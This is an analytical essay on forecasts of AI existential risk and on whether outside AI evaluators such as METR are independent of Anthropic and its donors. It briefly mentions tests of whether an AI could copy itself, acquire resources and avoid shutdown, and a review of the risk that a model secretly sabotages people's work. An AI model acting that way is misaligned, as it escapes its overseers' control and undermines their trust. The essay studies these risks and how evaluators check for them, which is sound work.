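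There is little evidence that the contest changed the funder's mind. When readers asked, Schukraft, the organiser, told them not to assume that the entries had moved the judges' views much. Schukraft added that the judges sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. Readers therefore can't tell which arguments, if any, persuaded the judges.

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund announced a contest in which it published its own probabilities and offered its largest prizes for arguments that changed them by a stated amount. The fund collapsed before it could pay those prizes.

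### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at predicting world events in tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay accurate over several years. They don't need a background in AI, so researchers can ask for estimates from people whose careers don't depend on the answer.

Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, asked some of them for probabilities on the six premises that Carlsmith's written reviewers had assessed. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023.

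| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

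The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it likelier that people would build these systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make. They disagreed with him about what would happen next, above all about whether a badly behaved AI could permanently defeat humanity. (Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2% rather than 1%, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' totals.)

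Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepted that the superforecasters' low estimates should lower his own estimate a little, since high ones would have raised it.

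He also thought the sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics, and he is right that a good record at predicting elections doesn't qualify anyone to say whether a future run by AIs would be a disaster. But that premise accounts for only a factor of 2.4 in the disagreement, while the premise about disempowerment, which is a prediction, accounts for a factor of 8.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

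The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus.

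The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

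Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were, a rare direct measurement of the insularity that critics complain about. One participant admitted afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. Someone who misjudges what others believe can still be right about AI, but may prepare the wrong arguments for them.

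Participants may also have debated less than the tournament's design suggests. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that their group had hardly argued at all and that most of its superforecasters had not explored the arguments in any depth. If that was common, the tournament measured how far apart the two groups were when they started, but it provides little evidence about whether argument could bring them together.

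### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) how they assembled two camps of eleven people each.

In the earlier tournament, the sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. FRI expected everyone in the concerned camp to give at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. It started with names that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists.

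FRI picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so they aren't a fair sample of outside opinion. At the start, their median estimate was a 0.10% chance of a catastrophe, which included the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given an estimate nearly four times as high for extinction alone.

The two camps argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 barely moved:

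| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% probably had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the study had no comparison group of concerned people who followed the news but skipped the debate. Only one of the six seems to have changed their mind about the underlying argument, citing a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

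Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock very well either. In a survey at the end, members of each camp described the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. The summaries did have gaps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried side's first argument, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive.

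This sort of outcome is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them still valued the project because it showed the conditions under which each side's theory held.

### What the two camps disagreed about

The camps agreed on some questions that people often assume divide them. The median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. "Powerful" meant better than people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable over the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%.

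Much of the disagreement is about speed. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

These disagreements rested on different ideas about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, and they were more willing to rely on theory. One commenter on FRI's summary thought it damning that the concerned group's arguments had failed to persuade people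 with good forecasting records. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. That gives them a motive for bias but doesn't show that they were biased.

FRI also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. If *U* is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and *C* is a "yes" on the short-term question, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

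$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). A question is useful as a crux if the answer would change her estimate a lot and she doesn't already know it. By FRI's measure, she would learn 5% to 10% as much from this question as from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen.

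The search for cruxes drew on about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if that happened, and the concerned participants would become less worried if it didn't. On average, though, even this question would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many economic questions that people argue about did worse.

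Another informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks people mostly expect trusted peers who change their minds to have learned something new. That is sensible for each person, but if a whole camp changes its mind, the number of independent judgments may be far smaller than the number of people, because their errors are correlated.

### Whether the outsiders forecast better

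By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters did worse than the other group on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
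|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four results mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single result, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1, which would be right if the results were independent.

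The experts overestimated green technology more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Experts who expect big changes may look accurate on AI but not on hydrogen.

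These results don't show who is right about extinction. In FRI's data, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate forecasters differed in how worried they were. One would expect a low correlation if predicting test scores and predicting the end of civilisation take different skills, though 38 questions may be too few to detect a modest link.

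The benchmark results count against one of the sceptics' reasons. Some of them thought AI would not be dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2100, and spread their 30% risk fairly evenly over a thousand years. If AI is developing faster than they assumed, more of that 30% should fall before 2100. But a model's score on a maths test has little bearing on whether it would try to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, or whether governments would stop it in time.

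Later forecasts suggest that superforecasters now expect somewhat faster progress in AI than they did before. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These experts differ from those in the 2022 tournament, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a skilled outsider can now expect AGI slightly sooner than an expert does and may still think extinction very unlikely.

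The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. Answers from FRI's regular panel deserve less weight than those from the adversarial collaboration, because experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

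Outsiders have to check FRI's own summaries too. Bouchard complained that FRI had asked its survey panellists to guess how many of their colleagues would choose each scenario of AI progress, then reported the answer as the scenario's probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the "rapid" scenario. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment accused FRI of another misleading summary, about how soon AI would forecast better than people. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in that dispute.

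A single percentage can also hide how little a forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and a decision-maker learns more from both numbers than from one number in between. An institute that asks outsiders about extinction could likewise ask for the lowest and highest figures they would defend, since two people who both say 1% may have very different ranges in mind.

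### When the donor pays for the criticism

FRI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, the donor whose beliefs it has tested. *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists another $10.1 million, each over three years. Open Philanthropy also paid for the adversarial collaboration and took over the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report from the FTX Future Fund, which had started the review. Even a superforecaster without a grant, or a job or friends in the field, was therefore doing work that an EA donor had paid for.

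The 2022 tournament had the fewest funding conflicts, though it still had some. Schukraft says Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for it, but the foundation had supported Tetlock's planning work in October 2021. Open Philanthropy recommended the $6.3 million in December 2022, after the forecasting had ended and about seven months before FRI published the results. FRI therefore had a strong financial reason not to embarrass its new funder while writing up the results. It published them anyway, and Open Philanthropy gave it the $75,000 prize for what Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI.

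This is good evidence that a donor can pay for unwelcome answers and get them. It is better evidence than finding no punished critics would be, because somebody did publish the criticism and the funder then gave the institute more money. But it is only one institute, and one of its findings, that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, suits a donor who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast.

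Donors can also influence a check without changing its results. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested some of the concerned participants and recommended some of the reading for the sceptics, who also had to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders. It was reasonable to let worried people choose their own best advocates, but the sceptics were given extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, while the concerned participants had no comparable course in the sceptics' case. The project was therefore better at testing whether the donor's arguments could persuade outsiders than the reverse. A future project could let each camp set the other's reading.

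The donor also decides what to do with the answer, and the difference between 20% and 0.12% could matter greatly to that decision. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current size. With eight billion people alive, a 20% risk means the money saves 16 million lives on average, at about $60 each. A 0.12% risk means it saves 96,000, at about $10,400 each. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, AI safety is a far better buy than nets on the first estimate and a worse one on the second. Counting future generations would favour AI safety in both cases. Several sceptics also thought that even 1% was alarmingly high.

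Coefficient Giving could publish the probability it uses when it divides money between AI and other causes, along with the weight it gives to outside forecasts. Critics could then see whether the forecasts it paid for had affected its grants. Coefficient Giving could also let someone else choose the forecasters and write the questions, as Koivula and Tlaie want for tests of AI models, and pay the full amount in advance so that forecasters wouldn't risk losing later payments by giving an unwelcome answer.

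## Judging a claim of independence: METR and Anthropic in 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and to accept embedded evaluators. These are people from an outside organisation who have almost the same access as the company's staff and who report on its safety practices and incidents. That month Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR. Two days after the essay, a critic claimed that METR was not an outsider.

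### Bass's allegation and the replies

The critic, Kevin Bass, writes on Substack and posted the claim on X as kevinnbass (2026). He argued that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where they rose in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures, he said, is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations that includes METR. If Anthropic failed, he reasoned, many of METR's funders would fail with it, so METR can't risk hurting the company. Bass concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He also accused the same funders of paying for frightening articles about AI, which he said generate hype for Anthropic's models and create work for evaluators.

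The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check whether Bass was right. The payroll claim seems to be wrong. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Bass describes only grants from a foundation that owns some of Anthropic's shares, not a payment from Anthropic itself.

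The shares exist, and Moskovitz replied that they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". That answers a charge of greed but not Bass's complaint, which was that the foundation's grantees benefit. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. His correction is fair because Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, but most of the money Coefficient gives away is still Moskovitz's and Tuna's.

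Bass overstated how much is known about the stake's size. Forbes put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass treated this upper limit as the actual value. He also said the stake makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets, and Anthropic's name doesn't appear in it. Adding $7.7 billion to that would make the stake about 43% of the total, though the other assets may have changed in value since the filing.

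It is less clear that any of this money reaches METR. The donors that METR thanks on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. But the list ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without the names of those who paid into them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects covered by its confidentiality policy, so METR may be leaving some information off the public list on purpose.

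Even if Bass is right about the grants, the pressure on METR may be modest. Let *g* be the share of METR's income that comes from the foundation, *s* the share of the foundation's assets that is in Anthropic, and *d* the fall in Anthropic's share price. If the foundation cuts all its grants in proportion to its losses, the fraction of its income that METR loses is

$$g \times s \times d$$

Suppose the foundation provides half of METR's income and 43% of its assets are in Anthropic. A report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost METR about 2% of its income. If Anthropic became worthless, METR would lose about 22%, which would hurt but probably wouldn't force it to close. METR could settle the matter by publishing what percentage of its income comes from each large donor, along with any AI shares those donors own.

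### Attacks from the White House

People close to the US government attacked the wider effective altruism movement at about the same time. David Sacks had already accused EA donors of making AI look too dangerous. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he described organisations tied to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families".

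The memo's phrase is about which causes deserve money, and someone who cares a great deal about shrimp could still measure an AI model correctly. Sacks's charge does bear on METR, but to support it he would need to show that METR's measurements are too alarming.

Bass makes almost the opposite accusation, that METR will hide problems to protect Anthropic. He connects this to the charge of exaggeration by arguing that fear of AI makes Anthropic more valuable, so an alarming report and a reassuring one would both serve the company. The combined accusation can't be tested because it fits either report, so exaggeration and leniency need separate evidence.

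### What Anthropic agreed to in October

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, which adds employee-level access.

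Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally can't see model architecture either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six work apart from the rest of METR, so that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they find.

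Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

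Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is probably that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a regulator chooses a bank's examiners and the bank can't dismiss them.

### Grading METR's ties

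METR's own disclosures are the best place to start, because an organisation has little reason to invent a conflict of interest for itself. METR says that AI companies give it access to their models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had piloted informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had received non-public access and computing credits from them. METR said it had no formal arrangement with any company at that time.

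METR also discloses that it thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. This is a prior opinion rather than a conflict of interest, but it matters to anyone who suspects METR of exaggerating.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the field's links to industry, reports that one of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic before its stock market flotation was discussing a job at the company. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, and this is the most uncomfortable item on it, because someone who hopes to be hired by a company has an obvious reason not to embarrass it.

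The table adds the ties that other people have reported. "Lenient" means that the tie could make METR too kind to Anthropic.

| Tie | Status | What is known | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from Anthropic | Alleged by Bass, contradicted by METR | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Lenient |
| Grants from Moskovitz's foundation | Alleged | METR doesn't list it as a donor, but the list is incomplete | Unclear |
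| Grants from Jaan Tallinn | Documented | His fund's 2025 round recommended $548,000 for METR; he was an early investor in Anthropic | Unclear |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Documented, size disputed | His foundation owns them; Forbes's upper limit is 0.8% | Lenient, if the foundation funds METR |
| Free model access | Documented by METR | Free tokens and non-public access | Lenient |
| Shared offices | Documented by Anthropic | Desks and hardware for six METR staff | Lenient |
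| Family and friendship | Marriages documented, influence only alleged | Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Moskovitz's main grantmaker, is married to Anthropic's president | Unclear |
| Job talks | Documented by METR, according to Bak-Coleman | One evaluator on the assessment published in November | Lenient |
| Belief that AI could escape control | Documented by METR | METR's website | Alarming |

The best-documented link between METR's donors and Anthropic's shares therefore runs through Tallinn, whom Bass's post doesn't mention. It is also small. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and $548,000 is less than 1% of that. (Protos turned the $71 million into $142 million a year, which assumes that the next six months will go equally well. Some of the commitments may also cover several years.)

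Karnofsky's marriage connects Anthropic to a grantmaker he has left, and METR is at least one step further away. The shared offices are more worrying. Six people who eat lunch with Anthropic's staff every day may find it harder to write something that gets a member of that staff into trouble, but it is hard to learn how a company really works without spending time there.

The free access matters most. METR could replace a donor, but it can't study an unreleased Anthropic model without Anthropic. If an evaluator reviews a company once a year and has a 90% chance of being invited back each time, it can expect nine more reviews on average. If a harsh report lowers the next chance to 60% and later chances return to 90%, the average falls to six, and the evaluator can see this without the company threatening anyone.

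### Whether METR exaggerates the danger

One of METR's reviews is fairly direct evidence against exaggeration. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence was inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. An evaluator inclined to exaggerate could have stopped at that criticism, but METR agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported that conclusion.

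METR's correction to its time horizons in March also made recent models look slightly less capable.

The harder case is the assessment that METR published on 5 November, after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

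This was an alarming result, but METR didn't choose the most alarming numbers available. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR dismissed the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of this, although the group believed that the pace had doubled.

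METR's findings seem to have surprised its staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that METR's Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That counts against the idea that their beliefs shaped how they interpreted the data. But people who already think AI could escape human control might be quick to accept evidence that it is improving fast.

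Interpreting METR's finding, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. METR itself said only that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, and that it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

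Nobody outside the two organisations can properly check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

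The documentation for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Once those models are on sale, this part of the result will be easier to test, because outsiders can run them on public benchmarks and see whether the scores fit METR's trend. If the models are much weaker than METR reported, Sacks will have some of the evidence he needs.

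### Whether METR goes easy on Anthropic

The review of the February risk report is also the best evidence that METR was not lenient. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Most seriously, METR thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously well before it could do all of the work.

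METR published the original review alongside a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and told readers to refer to the original. This was good practice because publishing only the updated version would have hidden some of Anthropic's mistakes.

METR still agreed with Anthropic about the risk, so a determined critic could say that it disputed the evidence and then gave the company the verdict it wanted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that the same model might secretly undermine people's work, was also milder. It found the evidence generally clearly represented and asked for more analysis in some places. But both verdicts may have been correct, and an evaluator that never agreed with Anthropic would be biased against the company.

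The November assessment is weaker evidence about the evaluator's leniency than it looks, because its finding both embarrassed Anthropic and could help sell the company's shares. It was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR made it more awkward by saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

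A fairer test would compare how METR treats different companies. Someone could take METR's reviews of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, remove the names and ask raters how severe each criticism was and how strong the company's evidence had been. If METR demanded less evidence from Anthropic for the same conclusion, that would suggest favouritism. There may be too few METR reviews for a clear answer, but a study covering several evaluators might be possible. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that companies publish about their models, and about a third (roughly 166) were not internal to the company.

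METR's published work contradicts the crude version of Bass's charge. An organisation that couldn't risk hurting Anthropic would not have announced that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report was inadequate. METR could still be lenient in subtler ways, because it depends on Anthropic's goodwill even though it doesn't work for the company, and readers can't see any questions it decided not to press.

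### The evaluators' own standard

METR and similar organisations have tried to define independence for themselves. Transluce, itself an evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Among other things, evaluators using AEF-1 confirm that the company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over them, and disclose conflicts of interest. METR filled in the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

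The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. Over 100 people signed it, including Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two worry about very different harms from AI. One METR employee signed in a personal capacity. The letter came out four weeks before Anthropic announced its terms, so it is a useful standard for judging them.

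| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's terms with METR |
|---|---|
| The evaluator is independent, keeps editorial control and discloses conflicts | Largely met: no company money and no veto |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Not yet met: only METR has top-tier access |
| Findings and evidence are public, apart from time-limited redactions for a few reasons | Partly met: METR can object to redactions, but no time limit has been reported |
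| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | No guarantee reported |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' data | Mostly met: model architecture is normally off limits |

The condition about redactions may matter most. The letter allows companies to protect critical intellectual property, and Anthropic could say that nearly everything about how it trains a model is critical. The heavy redactions in the November assessment show how much a company may want to remove when a report describes how it makes progress. McCandlish says that assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic has broken the October terms.

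### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced links between the forum's members, AI companies and EA charities. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators were funded by "Carboniferous Giving". People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published five criticisms of it on 3 December.

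**Former and future jobs.** AEF-1's checklist covers whether any evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. He is right that journals ask for more. *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before submission.

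METR's evaluator is an example of this gap. The evaluator was only discussing a job at Anthropic, so METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous work. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which surely covers job talks, and METR did disclose them. But a general requirement works only if someone remembers that a fact is relevant. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's old job. A question about the past four years would have covered it.

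AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't prohibit a rival from doing so. It only requires the evaluator to disclose a rival's shares. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

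Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over it, so the example shows a gap in the standard rather than known wrongdoing. Such a tie could also make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI, which people who worry only about leniency may miss.

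Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in a company to his sister, and says that none of AEF-1's specific questions would reveal this. A question about siblings and parents would be easy to add. Friendships are harder to cover, since a full list of friends in a field this small would be long and nearly useless. The forum could ask only about close friends and relatives who have some authority over the work under evaluation or over the evaluator's funding.

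AEF-1 can't stop a company from influencing a report through the evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism as it applies to METR. Journal rules don't help much, because academic reviewers don't need an author's permission to review the next paper. The forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, and the evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation.

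AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to find out whether their donors own shares in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks for this, though journals usually ask authors only who funded them, not what the funder owns. The extra question seems reasonable in a field where a few donors provide most of the money and several of them were early investors in AI companies. Asking it would also have helped METR avoid some of the argument with Bass.

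Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest and runs to about 19 pages, whereas the medical journal editors' policy takes about one page. His comparison with oil companies is less convincing, because METR's known donors are foundations and individuals, not AI companies. He would reply that an investor can still influence an evaluator when the money passes through a charity, and he would be right about a donor who provides most of an evaluator's budget.

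He quotes a good test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. The job talks probably would reduce that person's trust materially. By its own standard, METR should have taken that evaluator off the assessment, or at least kept them away from its conclusions.

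### What would make evaluators more independent

Many of the proposed remedies would reassure the public, but fewer would change what an evaluator writes. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Remedy | Effect on bias | Effect on suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on job talks during an evaluation and for a period afterwards | Large for the people concerned | Large |
| Recusal of staff with conflicts | Moderate | Moderate |
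| Pooled or public funding | Large if the fund also chooses the evaluator, otherwise small for METR | Large |
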